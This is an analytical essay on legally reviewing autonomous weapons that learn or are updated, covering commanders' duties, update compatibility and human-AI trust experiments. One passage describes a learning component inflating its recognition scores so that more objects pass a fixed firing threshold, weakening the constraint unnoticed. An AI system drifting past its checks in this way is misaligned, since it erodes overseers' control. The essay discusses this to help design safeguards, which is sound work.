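Designers can avoid part of this problem by putting fixed limits outside the learning part. A separate, frozen program checks every shot the learning part proposes. The learning part cannot alter this program, which might block any shot outside a marked area, within 200 metres of a hospital on the map, or after a certain hour. A 2018 report from the office of the US Secretary of Defense recommended this kind of architecture for the most adaptive systems and advised developers to build it in early.

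Let G be the set of behaviours that the fixed program permits. Whatever the weapon learns, its behaviour stays within G. If reviewers can show that G lies within L, the condition holds for any interval, and they do not need to predict what the weapon will learn. They need only test the fixed program, which is much simpler. This is a good but limited answer to the objection about testing.

Fixed limits work for things that the fixed program can measure for itself, such as position, time, direction of fire and number of rounds. The program cannot determine from these measurements whether the people in a truck are soldiers. To stop the weapon from firing within 50 metres of a passer-by, it would first have to recognise the passer-by, which would require trained software with its own errors. Fixed limits can therefore control where and when a weapon fires much better than whom it hits. A sensible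 design for the hypothetical weapon would let the part that shoots learn and freeze the part that locates targets.

William Boothby, who writes on weapons law, applied a similar distinction in 2018. He thought it acceptable for a weapon to learn to detect civilians and other protected people more reliably, but unlawful for it to learn to loosen constraints that its makers had set to reflect targeting law. For everything in between, he wanted tests to establish how the design limits the learning and whether every possible outcome would comply with the law. Unless the fixed limits are strong, this again requires predicting all outcomes.

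Learning can also weaken a constraint without changing it. Suppose a fixed rule allows a weapon to fire only when its recognition software gives a target a score of at least 0.9. If the software learns to give everything higher scores, more objects, such as lorries, will reach 0.9 and the weapon will fire at more of them. A reviewer who checked only the rule would find nothing wrong. The limits should therefore depend as little as possible on information from the part that learns.

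Armed forces already place external limits on autonomous weapons. The ICRC's position paper on autonomous weapons (2025) reports that armed forces generally use these weapons only against military objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present, and nearly always with an operator who can intervene. Under such limits, a weapon that defends a ship at sea could learn a good deal about aiming without endangering many civilians. The ICRC also sees a trend towards using autonomous weapons against more types of target and in more situations. A geographic limit protects civilians much less if the weapon is targeting lorries near a town.

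### Systems that report their own changes

People still have to check whatever the fixed limits cannot control while the weapon is in service. In *Article 36 Reviews*, Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) proposed automating some of this work. A system would report what it had learned and how it had changed, so that users could tell whether it might need a new legal review.

Such a report would be more helpful if a separate program ran the current software on the same recorded scenes every night and compared the results with those of the reviewed version. The report might then show that the weapon now marks 3 of 500 ambulances as targets, where the reviewed version marked none. A message that a million internal numbers had changed overnight would be accurate but useless. The nightly comparison is an automatic regression test, and like all such tests, it finds only faults that show up in the recorded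 scenes.

Somebody must also read the report and be able to act on it. In 1991, the recorders that Israeli crews attached to their Patriots produced the right measurements, but the crew at Dhahran never received a limit on how many hours it could run its system. The Lieber Institute's article on war algorithms mentions a German practice that might help. Germany reviews cyber tools alongside the planning of the operation and the precautions for the attack. If it did the same with learning weapons, a lawyer would see the latest report just before the commander's decision, but would still need a technician to explain it.

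Suppliers hold much of the evidence that a legal review needs. Goussac and Liivoja warn that trade secrets, classification and fear of liability may keep it from the state's reviewers. Pump Court Chambers' *The weapon that changes after you field it*, which a barrister wrote for arms developers, recommends change records that show what differs between two releases. It also warns that each update may have to wait for a review. The possible delay gives a supplier a commercial reason to describe its changes as minor, so the state should test that description before accepting it.

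Other countries and the public can rarely tell whether a state does so. Article 36 (2016), a campaign group named after the provision, explains that states do not have to share their reviews, that no international body oversees them, and that there are no agreed standards for carrying them out.

### What the commander should receive

The state is responsible for working out R and L, which no commander could do in the hour before an attack. Commanders need the results in a form that lets them check whether a particular attack falls within them. Buchan describes legal review as a "dyadic process" because it should also inform commanders how to use a weapon lawfully. Reviewers know how the weapon performed in tests, while the commander knows the road, the weather and who is likely to be there.

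The conditions of use are the most familiar part. The ICRC's guide recommends adding them to the rules of engagement or the operating procedures for the weapon. Buchan cites a 2023 meeting at which several experts said that users and their legal advisers must understand the circumstances for which the state had reviewed an autonomous weapon, including the expected threat and the command arrangements. The experts thought this would also help users recognise when they needed further review and when ordinary legal advice was enough.

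For a weapon that learns in use, the commander also needs to know which parts can learn, what the fixed limits are, and when the approval expires. For the hypothetical weapon, all of this could fit on a card:

- Use only against military vehicles, in daylight, inside the marked area and outside towns.
- The weapon may adjust its aim. It may not change how it recognises targets.
- It cannot fire within 200 metres of the hospitals and schools on its map. It may not recognise civilians in the open.
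- This approval ends six days after the review or after 40 engagements, whichever comes first.

The limit on engagements exists because the weapon learns from experience. A unit may reach the limit in a day if it fires 100 times, but it learns nothing during a week in storage. Reviewers who give only a date are assuming a rate of use, and they should state it.

The card should also explain what to do when the approval is about to expire. If the review met the condition, everything the weapon could have learned by the deadline is lawful in the approved conditions, so the operator can switch off the learning before then and keep using the weapon. The system is then frozen, and drift is the main remaining concern. If the learning is still on when the deadline passes, the review no longer covers what the weapon may have become. The commander would then have to stop using it or, if the operator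 has kept a copy, restore the version that the reviewers tested.

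## What a commander must know before ordering an attack

An approval card of this kind is useful only while it describes the weapon the commander is about to use. Suppose a commander has 80 attack drones and an hour to decide whether to launch them into a valley. The drones are autonomous weapons, which select and strike targets without further human input once launched. Each carries one warhead and searches for military vehicles. The ministry tested and approved the software in October. After the first snow, enemy crews covered their vehicles with white netting and the drones began to miss them, so the supplier retrained the software on winter footage and installed a new version two days ago. The system is frozen again and looks the same to the operator as before.

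A staff officer tells the commander that the software's accuracy was 98.8 per cent in October and is 96.9 per cent in the supplier's tests of the new version. Intelligence staff estimate that the valley contains 1,000 vehicles, 50 of them military. The two accuracy figures are close, and the commander must decide whether she needs to ask anything else about the software.

### From knowing the weapon to predicting the attack

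*A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Kwik, 2022) sets out what such a commander needs and in what order. Jonathan Kwik, who researches international law at the Asser Institute in The Hague, collected statements about human control of autonomous weapons that governments, organisations and scholars made between 2013 and 2021. He arranged what the statements had in common to follow the steps armed forces take when planning an attack.

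The first step is awareness, which has three parts. Technical awareness means understanding what the weapon can and cannot do, including how it chooses targets and how often it errs. Contextual awareness means knowing the place and who is there. Interaction awareness means knowing how the weapon will react to that place and to enemy countermeasures. In the valley, the commander might know that the drones recognise vehicles by shape and heat, and that farmers are taking feed to their animals this week. Interaction awareness would include knowing that the software tends to mistake a snow-covered tractor with a warm engine for a gun carrier. Retraining the software can make her technical and interaction awareness outdated, though not her knowledge of the valley.

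Awareness helps a commander decide whether to use the weapon at all and what limits to place on it. Kwik considers the first decision the most powerful form of control, because a commander who doubts a weapon can refuse to use it. If she does use it, she can restrict the types of target, the area and the hours, and can close a road to keep civilians away. If the design allows it, she can also choose whether the weapon keeps learning during use. An operator may watch the drones and call them back, though Kwik's sources disagree about whether the law requires this.

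Awareness and limits together let the commander predict what the attack will do, which she must do to make her judgements under Article 57. Kwik argues that the same steps make it easier to hold a commander criminally responsible. After the attack, she should examine the results and use them in the next decision. The first strikes by a retrained system may provide the first evidence of how the new version behaves outside the supplier's tests.

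Kwik thinks a commander can make up for weak awareness by setting tighter limits. A commander who knew nothing about the update could send the drones only against an artillery position with no civilians for miles around. This is sensible, but to know how tight the limits must be, she needs some idea of how badly the weapon might behave, unless there is almost nobody it could hit by mistake. Kwik also cites an earlier argument he made with Tom van Engers, that a commander may understand an opaque system so poorly that no use of it would be lawful. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that tighter limits can make up for weak awareness.

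Kwik built the framework by combining people's statements about what control requires, and he gave each statement the same weight, whoever made it. He left open how much of each element the law requires.

### Joining the approval to the attack

Kwik summarised his book on the legal question in the Lieber Institute's *Lawfully Using Autonomous Weapon Technologies* (2024). The book starts with a commander who already has the weapon, whether it went through a long review or was smuggled across the border. Commanders learn from experience when a rocket launcher endangers civilians, but not that a reflection from a stained-glass window can make an otherwise reliable autonomous weapon fail. Testers cannot find every such problem either, because the possible inputs are endless.

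Kwik proposes that programmers, reviewers and commanders agree on an intended operational environment, a description of the conditions of use for which the system was designed, tested and approved. His example is use against regular forces in towns and suburbs of medium to low density, in daytime and without extreme weather. The commander can rely on the reviewers' legal assessment only while she stays within the agreed conditions.

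This divides the work between the commander and the state. By the time a weapon reaches the front, the commander cannot change its reliability, how easily people can understand it or how well it was reviewed. The state must therefore clearly define the weapon's intended operational environment and provide accuracy figures and training. The commander must compare that environment with the valley and decide whether and how to attack. Kwik does not expect her to study half a dozen measures of accuracy while planning.

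William Boothby divides the responsibility similarly in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026). He writes that commanders are entitled to assume that the systems their state issues are lawful, within any limits in the review or the instructions for use. If the intended circumstances of use change, commanders need further legal advice.

Retraining a system can mean that its approval no longer covers the version used in an attack, even if the wording of the approval hasn't changed. The October document might describe farmland and villages in daytime, and the valley might match that description exactly, but the ministry tested the previous version. The statement of the intended operational environment should therefore name the version it covers. Each new version should have its own statement, even if the wording is the same, so that the commander knows somebody has tested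 that version under those conditions.

### The case for relying on tests

Many people would say that this asks too much of a commander, since pilots fire missiles without knowing how the seeker works. ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* describes a pilot who launches a missile at an enemy radar he believes is a legitimate target. The missile flies some distance, switches on its seeker, and destroys a radar it detects. No human supervises it after launch, even if the radar is on the roof of a school. Deptula's *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* points out that armed forces have thousands of air-to-air missiles that home in on targets autonomously. If tests are enough for these weapons, it is fair to ask why software should be different.

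The philosopher Nathan Gabriel Wood has developed the argument in most detail. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (Wood, 2025) starts from the point that the law places duties on people and regulates how they use weapons. A bomb cannot distinguish a soldier from a cleaner, yet a commander can use one lawfully.

Wood imagines an enemy command centre in a city, with five to ten civilians inside. The attacker can destroy the building with a bomb, which would kill everyone in it, or send in an armed drone that recognises uniforms and weapons. The drone sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol, so the attacker expects it to kill three to five civilians. Wood argues that the attacker must choose the drone, despite its known errors, because it would do less harm.

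He adds that the law judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them when they decide. Lawyers call this the Rendulic rule, named for a German general whom an American tribunal tried after the Second World War. Commanders therefore need to understand their systems "well enough to adequately judge the risks", as they must with artillery.

In an earlier article, *Explainable AI in the military domain*, Wood (2024) argued that soldiers need to know when a weapon works and when it fails, but seldom why. Explanations can even mislead them. In one example he cites, an image-recognition program produced almost the same heat map to explain why a picture showed a husky and why the same picture showed a flute. Wood compares the soldier to a dog handler who can tell six kinds of sniffing apart in his own dog and knows which one means it has found food. An animal psychologist who had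 never met the dog could explain its motives better but would predict its behaviour less well.

Wood (2025) argues in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* that people can control an autonomous system by setting its parameters beforehand and limiting where they deploy it, without always having to supervise it live.

This case against requiring commanders to understand code is strong and seems mostly right, but it does not support relying on the staff officer's 96.9 per cent. In *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, Wood rejects a single reliability score because a rifle that seldom jams in a forest may jam often in a sandy desert. He describes missiles that lock on to the strongest radio source in their search area and cannot tell a civilian transmitter from a military one. Such a missile "predictably misbehaves" near civilian transmitters, and a commander who fires it there uses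 it negligently. On Wood's view, a commander should ask what an autonomous weapon does badly, whether it is likely to select civilians and, if so, in which situations and why.

Kwik and Wood disagree less than they first appear to, because both want the commander to know how the weapon behaves and to set limits accordingly. They differ more over explanations, which many of Kwik's sources consider necessary for control and Wood considers mainly useful to engineers.

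A harder problem for anyone who relies on tests, Boothby points out, is that a system can reach the right answers for the wrong reasons and later apply the same logic with disastrous results. Kwik repeats a well-known story, possibly apocryphal, about a program that seemed to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones but had learned to tell sunny skies from cloudy ones. Wood could fairly reply that testers would have caught this by photographing both kinds of tank in both kinds of weather, but they would have had to think of varying the weather.

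### When the weapon is not the one that people tested

Testers can fire some missiles of one design and reasonably draw conclusions about the rest because the missiles are nearly identical. The October tests likewise support a conclusion about the drones, but only for those running the October version of the software. The supplier has since changed the part of the software that classifies objects as targets.

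Manufacturers update missile software too, and a pilot whose missile has a new seeker program is in a similar position to the commander. But the radar-hunting missile's weakness comes from a simple rule, and a pilot who has learned the rule can use that knowledge until engineers change it. The drones' weaknesses come from a very large number of learned values. Retraining can change many of those values at once, so somebody has to measure the errors again.

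Wood's comparison with dogs supports this point. A handler knows one particular dog, and retraining is a little like replacing it overnight with another that looks the same. Wood also warns against assuming that people who have trained on similar systems can handle one they have not used. Some of the drone crew's experience since October is with a different version. In a footnote to his 2024 article, Wood excludes systems that learn in use from his argument because such learning can make behaviour much less predictable and responsible use much harder.

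The missile analogy therefore applies more narrowly. Test results can be enough for a commander if they cover the current version of the system and conditions like those of the attack, and include the errors that affect the decision.

### What a small fall in accuracy can hide

The supplier's retraining restored the drones' ability to find vehicles under white netting. The drones now detect 95 per cent of military vehicles, as they did in October. But the false-alarm rate, the share of civilian vehicles that the software marks as military, has risen from 1 to 3 per cent. The table applies both sets of rates to the 1,000 vehicles in the valley. The results are averages, so they include fractions of vehicles.

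| | October version, as tested | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles struck, out of 50 | 47.5 | 47.5 |
| Civilian vehicles struck, out of 950 | 9.5 | 28.5 |
| Total strikes | 57 | 76 |
| Overall accuracy | 98.8% | 96.9% |
| Share of strikes that hit civilian vehicles | 16.7% | 37.5% |

Accuracy has fallen by less than two percentage points, but the number of civilian vehicles struck has tripled. Accuracy has changed so little because every civilian vehicle the drones leave alone counts as a correct decision. There are more than 900 of these vehicles in this valley, so even a program that never marked anything as a target would be 95 per cent accurate here.

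If each civilian vehicle carries 1.5 people on average and a strike kills everyone inside, expected civilian deaths rise from about 14 to about 43. A commander who thought the attack proportionate at the lower figure might well think it excessive at the higher one.

The share of wrong strikes also depends on the mix of vehicles where the system is used. If only 10 of the 1,000 vehicles were military, even the October version would strike slightly more civilian vehicles than military ones, 9.9 against 9.5. No test report can therefore give the commander the share of wrong strikes to expect. Calculating it requires both the detection and false-alarm rates, which the state has to provide, and an estimate of the mix of vehicles, which her own staff have to make. Kwik divides the work in the same way.

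Wood's defence of the drone in the command centre would be less convincing here. In his example, the attack is directed at a single military building, so he can treat the civilians the drone shoots by mistake as incidental casualties. In the valley, the drones choose among vehicles spread over many miles, so a strike on a farmer's car is harder to describe as incidental to an attack on something else. Humanitarian law sets no maximum failure rate, as the SIPRI researchers found, but a commander who expects more than a third of the strikes to hit civilian vehicles would struggle to show that she had done everything feasible to verify the targets.

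A single false-alarm rate can also hide a dangerous exception. Trumbull (2025), in the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, imagines a weapon that identifies armoured vehicles with 99 per cent accuracy but mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. If 20 school buses were in the valley, the weapon would strike two on average. Two extra false alarms among 950 civilian vehicles would raise the overall rate by only 0.2 percentage points.

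Trumbull, a former legal adviser at the US State Department, shows how a commander could use this fact without knowing why the weapon makes the mistake. She could use the weapon only at night, when children are unlikely to be on the buses, keep it at least 500 feet from schools, and choose a smaller warhead. But if drones launched at night can search for 24 hours, she must also make sure they stop before morning.

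### Learning in use and training on the old version

The commander's drones are frozen, but suppose the supplier had switched on learning during use. In *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* (2020), the lawyer Shin-Shin Hua accepts that such weapons are hard to predict and that their decisions are hard to explain. But Hua disagrees with scholars who conclude that using them would be unlawful because nobody can meaningfully control them. Hua thinks that requiring human approval before every attack could sometimes lead to more civilian deaths, because a future system might process far more information than a person could.

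Hua adopts a test from the military lawyer Alan Schuller, under which a weapon needs no further human control while it operates if it will comply with the law to a reasonably predictable degree. The commander must be able to predict compliance, but she need not foresee every action. For example, she may not know which of five routes a drone will take, yet be confident that it will avoid the village on all of them.

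Hua would go further and require designers to programme the weapon to minimise civilian harm, a standard Hua calls "optimal predictability". This works well for goals that a computer can measure. One of Hua's examples is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, and the rules of Go determine who has won. A drone cannot measure civilian harm as exactly, because its mistakes in recognising civilians would distort the count.

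Even on Hua's permissive view, someone must judge before launch whether compliance is predictable, which depends on the system's learning stage. A commander who does not know that learning is enabled could assume that old test results still apply.

*Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* (West, 2024) applies the standard of "appropriate care" to the same decision. The phrase appears in a non-binding political declaration on military AI that the United States drafted. Leah West, a Canadian law professor who served ten years as an armoured officer, notes that it has no settled meaning in humanitarian law. She takes it to mean that commanders and operators make conscious decisions for the particular context. In making them, they should consider how the system functions, their training on it, their knowledge of the target and surroundings, and what the law requires.

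West thinks this largely matches what the law already expects of commanders. West argues that a commander needs predictability, training and discipline before she can rely on a system for which she bears legal responsibility. The state has to provide much of this, because it designs the system and the training course, and the commander has no time to arrange a week of instruction just before an attack.

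Retraining the software complicates the meaning of "training on the system". The commander may hold a valid certificate for the drones and have used them many times, but only with the October version. If the new version differs only in ways that do not affect her decisions, the certificate is still a good guide to her competence. If the new version has started to mistake tractors for gun carriers, she needs at least a briefing on that change. A course that teaches operators to check for changes before each mission would stay useful through more updates than one that teaches the faults of a single version.

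### Which facts the commander needs

The law requires a commander to know a fact about a system's state or learning stage if and only if the fact could change a judgement she must make under Article 57 and she can feasibly obtain it. The treaty does not state this test, but it follows from the article's wording. A fact that could not affect how she verifies targets, chooses weapons or weighs civilian harm would not help her comply, and a duty to do what is feasible cannot require her to find out what nobody could tell her in time.

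The first condition applies before she knows the false-alarm rate. The rate matters if a realistic figure, such as 3 per cent, would lead a reasonable commander to attack differently. If the target were a military airfield with no civilians on or near it, she would make the same decision at 1 per cent as at 3 per cent, so she would not need the figure. The facts she needs therefore depend on the attack. The table applies the test to the valley.

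| Fact | Could it change her judgement? | Can she obtain it within the hour? | Does she need it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software version | Yes, because the October tests cover only the old version | Yes, from the operator | Yes |
| Date of the last update | Only as a sign that the tests may be out of date | Yes, from the change record | Only if the version does not settle the matter |
| Test conditions | Yes, because they may differ from those in the valley | Yes, if the state has passed them on | Yes |
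| Error rates | Yes, especially false alarms by type of vehicle | Yes, if the state has passed them on | Yes |
| Whether learning in use is on | Yes, because test results may no longer apply | Yes, from the operator | Yes |
| Internal workings | Rarely, if she knows the errors they cause | No | No |

It is easy to give too much weight to the date of the last update, since a recent update may have made the software better or worse. An old date can also be a warning, because of drift like that caused by the white netting. Internal workings matter when an engineer discovers a problem like that of the program that recognised the weather, but even then the commander only needs to be told not to use the drones under cloud.

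Some facts meet the first condition but not the second. Suppose nobody has measured the new version's false-alarm rate. The commander does not break the law merely by lacking a figure that does not exist. But she knows it is missing, and she cannot assume that the October figure still applies. She would have to allow for a much worse rate by narrowing the attack, choosing another weapon or waiting. The state, however, could have ordered the measurement before it let the supplier install the update, so the gap in the commander's knowledge is evidence that the state failed in its own duties.

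A commander also cannot ask about an update that nobody has mentioned, and so must first ask whether anything has changed since the tests on which the approval rests. This takes about a minute, and a failure to ask would be hard to excuse under the Belgian reading of "feasible", which covers information that a commander could have obtained. The state should make the question unnecessary by telling the units that use the system about every change.

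In the valley, the commander asks for the error rates and learns that the false-alarm rate is now 3 per cent. Her scouts report a stretch of road with 100 vehicles, 40 of them military. If she confines the drones to that stretch and the rates hold there, they will strike 38 military vehicles and 1.8 civilian ones on average. That is 9.5 fewer military vehicles and almost 27 fewer civilian ones than if they searched the whole valley.

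She could also ask the operator to restore the October version. If the netting has cut that version's detection rate to 60 per cent, it would strike on average 24 military vehicles and 0.6 civilian ones on that stretch. The law has no formula for choosing between these options, and a reasonable commander might prefer either, depending on how urgently she needs to stop the vehicles.

If she uses the new version, she can launch the drones in groups of ten and have the operator check each group's results. On these estimates, fewer than 5 per cent of strikes should hit civilian vehicles, and the chance of three or more such hits in the first ten is below 1 in 100. If there are three or more, the scouts' count or the supplier's figure is probably wrong, and she should suspend the attack rather than launch the next group.

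## Experiments with people whose AI system was updated

A crew that has used the October version of the drone software for months knows things about it that no test report contains. The crew may have learned, for example, that the software is dependable on open roads but often wrong about vehicles under trees. An update can make this knowledge false even if it makes the software more accurate. Researchers have studied this problem with volunteers since at least 2019, mostly in simple games.

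### A more accurate system and a worse team

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, showed that improving an AI system can make the person and the system perform worse together. They describe the experiment in a workshop paper, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019). Workers hired on MTurk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, inspected 150 boxes for defects in a web game. For each box, a program called Marvin recommended an answer. The worker could accept it or press "compute", which always gave the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents. Marvin was right 80 per cent of the time, so a worker who accepted everything would break even on average.

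To make money, workers had to learn where Marvin failed. The researchers assigned the correct answers at random, so workers could not learn to judge the boxes themselves, but Marvin's errors followed a visible pattern. It might, for instance, be wrong about every blue square box. After 75 boxes, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85 per cent. For one group, the remaining errors all fell within the old pattern, for example only on small blue square boxes. For another, Marvin began to fail on boxes it had previously got right.

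The first group did better than workers whose Marvin never changed. The second group did worse because they had to learn a new pattern of errors, even though their Marvin was more accurate after the update. Hatherley (2025) notes in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* that teams eventually recover as users adjust, but that the period straight after an update could be dangerous in high-stakes work.

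### The compatibility score

Bansal and colleagues measure how far an update preserves what users have learned with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version gets right

Suppose the old version is right on 80 of 100 cases and the new one on 85, but both are right on only 68. Compatibility is 68 ÷ 80, or 0.85. The new version corrects 17 of the old version's 20 errors but makes 12 new ones, all in cases where users had learned to rely on the system.

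The prices in the box game show what those 12 errors can cost. The table gives a worker's earnings per 100 boxes.

| Worker's habit | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts only where the old version was right | $3.20 | $0.80 |
| Accepts everything | $0.00 | $1.00 |
| Accepts only where the new version is right | – | $3.40 |

A worker who knew the old version perfectly and kept the same habits would earn less after the update than a newcomer who accepted every recommendation. Learning the new pattern would eventually raise earnings by 20 cents per 100 boxes. But a worker who took 50 boxes to learn it would lose $1.20 and need another 600 boxes to make up the loss. The experiment ended 75 boxes after the update, so it measured the short-term loss. A crew that receives new software two days before an attack faces the same short-term loss in performance.

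Like an overall accuracy figure, the score counts all cases equally, so testers should calculate it separately for each type of object and setting that crews treat differently.

### How often updates break correct answers

Bansal and colleagues also trained programs to predict reoffending, loan defaults and hospital deaths, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The second version was better every time, but its compatibility with the first ranged from only 0.40 to 0.76. A version trained on 200 examples is weak, so two well-tested releases would probably be more compatible than these were.

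More recent evidence comes from software that companies released. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared old and new versions of small language models. In five updates within the same model family, average accuracy rose by between 4 and 20 percentage points. On one set of programming problems, the old versions had solved between 43 and 125 of the problems, and the new versions failed on 10 to 17 of those. Compatibility, the share of previously solved problems that the new version also solved, was therefore between 0.60 and 0.92. Software that recognises vehicles may behave differently, but *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci and colleagues, 2025) reports that updated image classifiers also make errors the old versions did not, most likely when developers add new categories. A supplier that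 teaches drone software to recognise a new type of launcher should therefore test it again on all the old types.

Sheng and Lu tested several signals that might warn users when an update had broken a case, including the new version's confidence in its answer and how far the two versions disagreed. None worked for every task and update. On a multiple-choice test, when the researchers looked only at questions the old version had got right, low confidence distinguished a broken answer from an intact one 82 to 85 per cent of the time. Without that filter the figure fell to between 59 and 63 per cent, where guessing would give 50. A crew in the field cannot apply the filter because it has no answer key to show which answers the old version got right, so these signals cannot yet replace tests by type of target.

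Developers can make updates more compatible during retraining. Training normally penalises a program for each error. Bansal and colleagues added a second penalty for errors on examples that the old version had got right:

total penalty = ordinary penalty + λ × penalty on examples the old version got right

Raising λ makes the new version keep more of the old one's correct answers. In the experiments, developers could gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but pushing it further reduced accuracy more noticeably. A ministry could reasonably ask suppliers for compatible updates, especially when crews will have no time to practise.

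### Telling users what has changed

Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, compared ways of informing users about an update. Their 280 participants, recruited online, watched a program move around a grid, collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava. In each of five rounds, participants corrected the program's moves and the researchers introduced a new version. One group of 69 read a text notice and received the new version automatically. The other groups watched the old and new versions side by side and chose between them. Depending on the group, they saw the versions on the grid where they had just corrected the program, on a random grid, or on the grid where the two versions' scores differed most.

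The choice of grid mattered most when the new version was worse on average across 18 test grids. In that case, participants who saw the grid with the largest difference chose correctly 72.7 per cent of the time. Those who saw the familiar grid did so 42.0 per cent of the time, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, even though the researchers had warned everyone that updates could make performance worse. The two groups were about equally satisfied with their demonstrations, so a crew's satisfaction with a briefing is a poor measure of whether it worked.

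The experiment provides little evidence about how well people use written notices, because the group that read one could not refuse the update. Participants may also have been unusually optimistic, since their own corrections had prompted each new version. But a notice that gives no details could do harm by restoring trust in a system whose fault the update has not fixed. Solomon and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Pareek and colleagues, which found that just telling users about an update can help restore their trust after failures.

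Suppliers sometimes update a system without notice. *What Lies Beneath?* (2025), a study of facial recognition for identifying people in historical photographs, explains that thorough testing can be impractical in specialised work, which often leads to silent updates. It found that changing the model affected users' performance and behaviour, and that users developed their own theories about what had happened.

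Some users test new versions themselves. A Tesla driver interviewed for *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023) described trying each update of the car's driving software on the same sections of road and not using it if it did something really bad there several times. This is a sensible informal regression test, but the driver learns mainly about those roads, much as participants who saw the familiar grid judged the new version well there and poorly elsewhere. A drone crew that tries every version on its own training ground would have the same problem.

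### A simulated reconnaissance mission

*Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with a task closer to military work, but it did not test an update. Sixty people each flew a simulated reconnaissance aircraft alongside a second one that a program controlled. In four-minute rounds, they had to identify targets, then fly closer to the hostile ones to identify their weapons, which could damage the aircraft. Twenty participants first read a six-page document about the program, 20 practised one round with it, and 20 had only a basic introduction.

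Average scores were nearly the same (1,287 points for the readers, 1,295 for those who had practised and 1,275 for the rest). The preparation mainly affected how people played the first two rounds. Readers and those who had practised were quicker to send the computer's aircraft, which could survive more damage, to do the dangerous work. Those who had practised were also more willing to let that aircraft choose its own targets. Eight of the 20 readers said they needed one or two rounds before they could apply what they had read, but in a real mission they would already have been carrying out the attack during those rounds.

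In the interviews, twenty-three participants valued knowing how the program chose targets and routes, because it helped them predict what it would do. Most found the exact formulas too complicated to use. This roughly supports Wood's view that soldiers mainly need to predict a weapon's behaviour, although a simple explanation of how the program worked evidently helped some people do that. Participants without a background in AI also tended to assume that all such programs keep learning as they run. A crew that believes this might expect a frozen system to stop making an error after a few examples, so a briefing should cover whether the system can learn in use.

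### From the laboratory to combat

These experiments are better evidence of how updates cause problems than of how serious those problems would be in war. The participants were online workers, students and university staff, and no lives were at stake. In the box game, workers could always get a perfect answer by giving up a few cents, but a commander who distrusts the software has to rely on scouts or other sensors, which also make mistakes.

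The largest difference is probably feedback. Workers in the box game learned after every decision whether they had been right. *Learning to Trust* (2026) found that people with immediate feedback adjust their trust from one trial to the next, and predicted that this would be harder when feedback is late or absent. After a drone strike, a crew may wait days to learn what it hit, or never find out. Crews might therefore take longer than the workers to notice that an update had introduced new errors. But armed forces can give crews briefings and drills, which the workers did not have.

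Most other experiments cannot settle the matter. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed 74 studies and found that the typical one had a single session, no practice and no feedback on results. Of the ten that gave some participants feedback, only three examined how people's use of AI changed from trial to trial. Armed forces could cheaply collect much of the missing evidence by giving trained crews recorded footage, changing the software halfway through an exercise and measuring the crews' errors before and after.

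### Notices, briefings and practice

For now, the existing results support sorting changes to a system by the kind of training the crew needs. Bansal and colleagues found that people learn an error pattern more easily when it depends on few features and has no exceptions. A crew can probably learn such a pattern from a briefing but would need practice to learn a complicated one.

| What the crew gets | When it is enough | Example |
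|---|---|---|
| Notice | Tests find no new errors that affect a decision | The new version uses less battery power |
| Briefing | The crew can describe the new error in a sentence and plan around it | The software mistakes snow-covered tractors for gun carriers |
| Practice before use | The crew must recognise the error quickly, unlearn a habit, or deal with errors that follow no simple pattern | A familiar command now launches a drone instead of preparing it |

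If errors still seem random after practice, more training will not help much, and the state should restrict the new version or withhold it. Briefings should also cover new errors before improvements. In the worked example, a worker who never learned about the 17 corrections would miss out on 68 cents per 100 boxes, while one who trusted the system on its 12 new errors would lose $1.92 in penalties.

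Practice needs well-chosen scenes. If a new error appears in 2 per cent of scenes, a crew that practises on 20 random scenes has a 33 per cent chance of seeing it, and would need about 150 scenes for a 95 per cent chance. Trainers who have compared the two versions can instead pick 20 scenes on which the versions differ, half showing new errors and half showing improvements. Solomon and colleagues' results support this approach. It would also avoid the kind of rote drill that taught Patriot crews to trust their displays.

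Crews might ignore notices if they receive too many. A supplier that releases a version every week would send 52 notices a year, of which perhaps four would matter. The content of notices may matter as well as their frequency. *CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) tested a chatbot for hiring, financial and legal tasks that was designed to respond with explanations when it estimated that a user trusted it too much. In the six such cases where the study recorded a correction instead, the correction narrowed the gap between the user's trust and the system's estimated trustworthiness every time. The study covered only 15 sessions and tested neither updates nor frequent notices, so it is weak evidence that specific corrections work better than explanations.

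The objection gets some support from evidence that people often keep the same opinion of a system even after seeing it succeed or fail. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) re-analysed 7,200 trials with 240 participants, who estimated after each trial how likely the AI was to be right in future. In 67.3 per cent of trials, participants did not change their estimate, though some may have changed their minds slightly without changing the number. How far a result differed from what they expected helped to predict whether they would change it. A notice about a specific and surprising failure may therefore be more likely to change people's opinion of a system than one that promises "improved performance".

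Showing people a system's failures also seems to work better than leaving them to discover the failures themselves. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that an unhelpful model still persuaded participants 61 per cent of the time when they were initially unsure of their answer. Reliance fell to 21 per cent, not significantly above chance, only when they were initially very confident and had received feedback that the model was consistently unhelpful. A commander new to an area will often be unsure, so may be especially likely to accept what the software marks.

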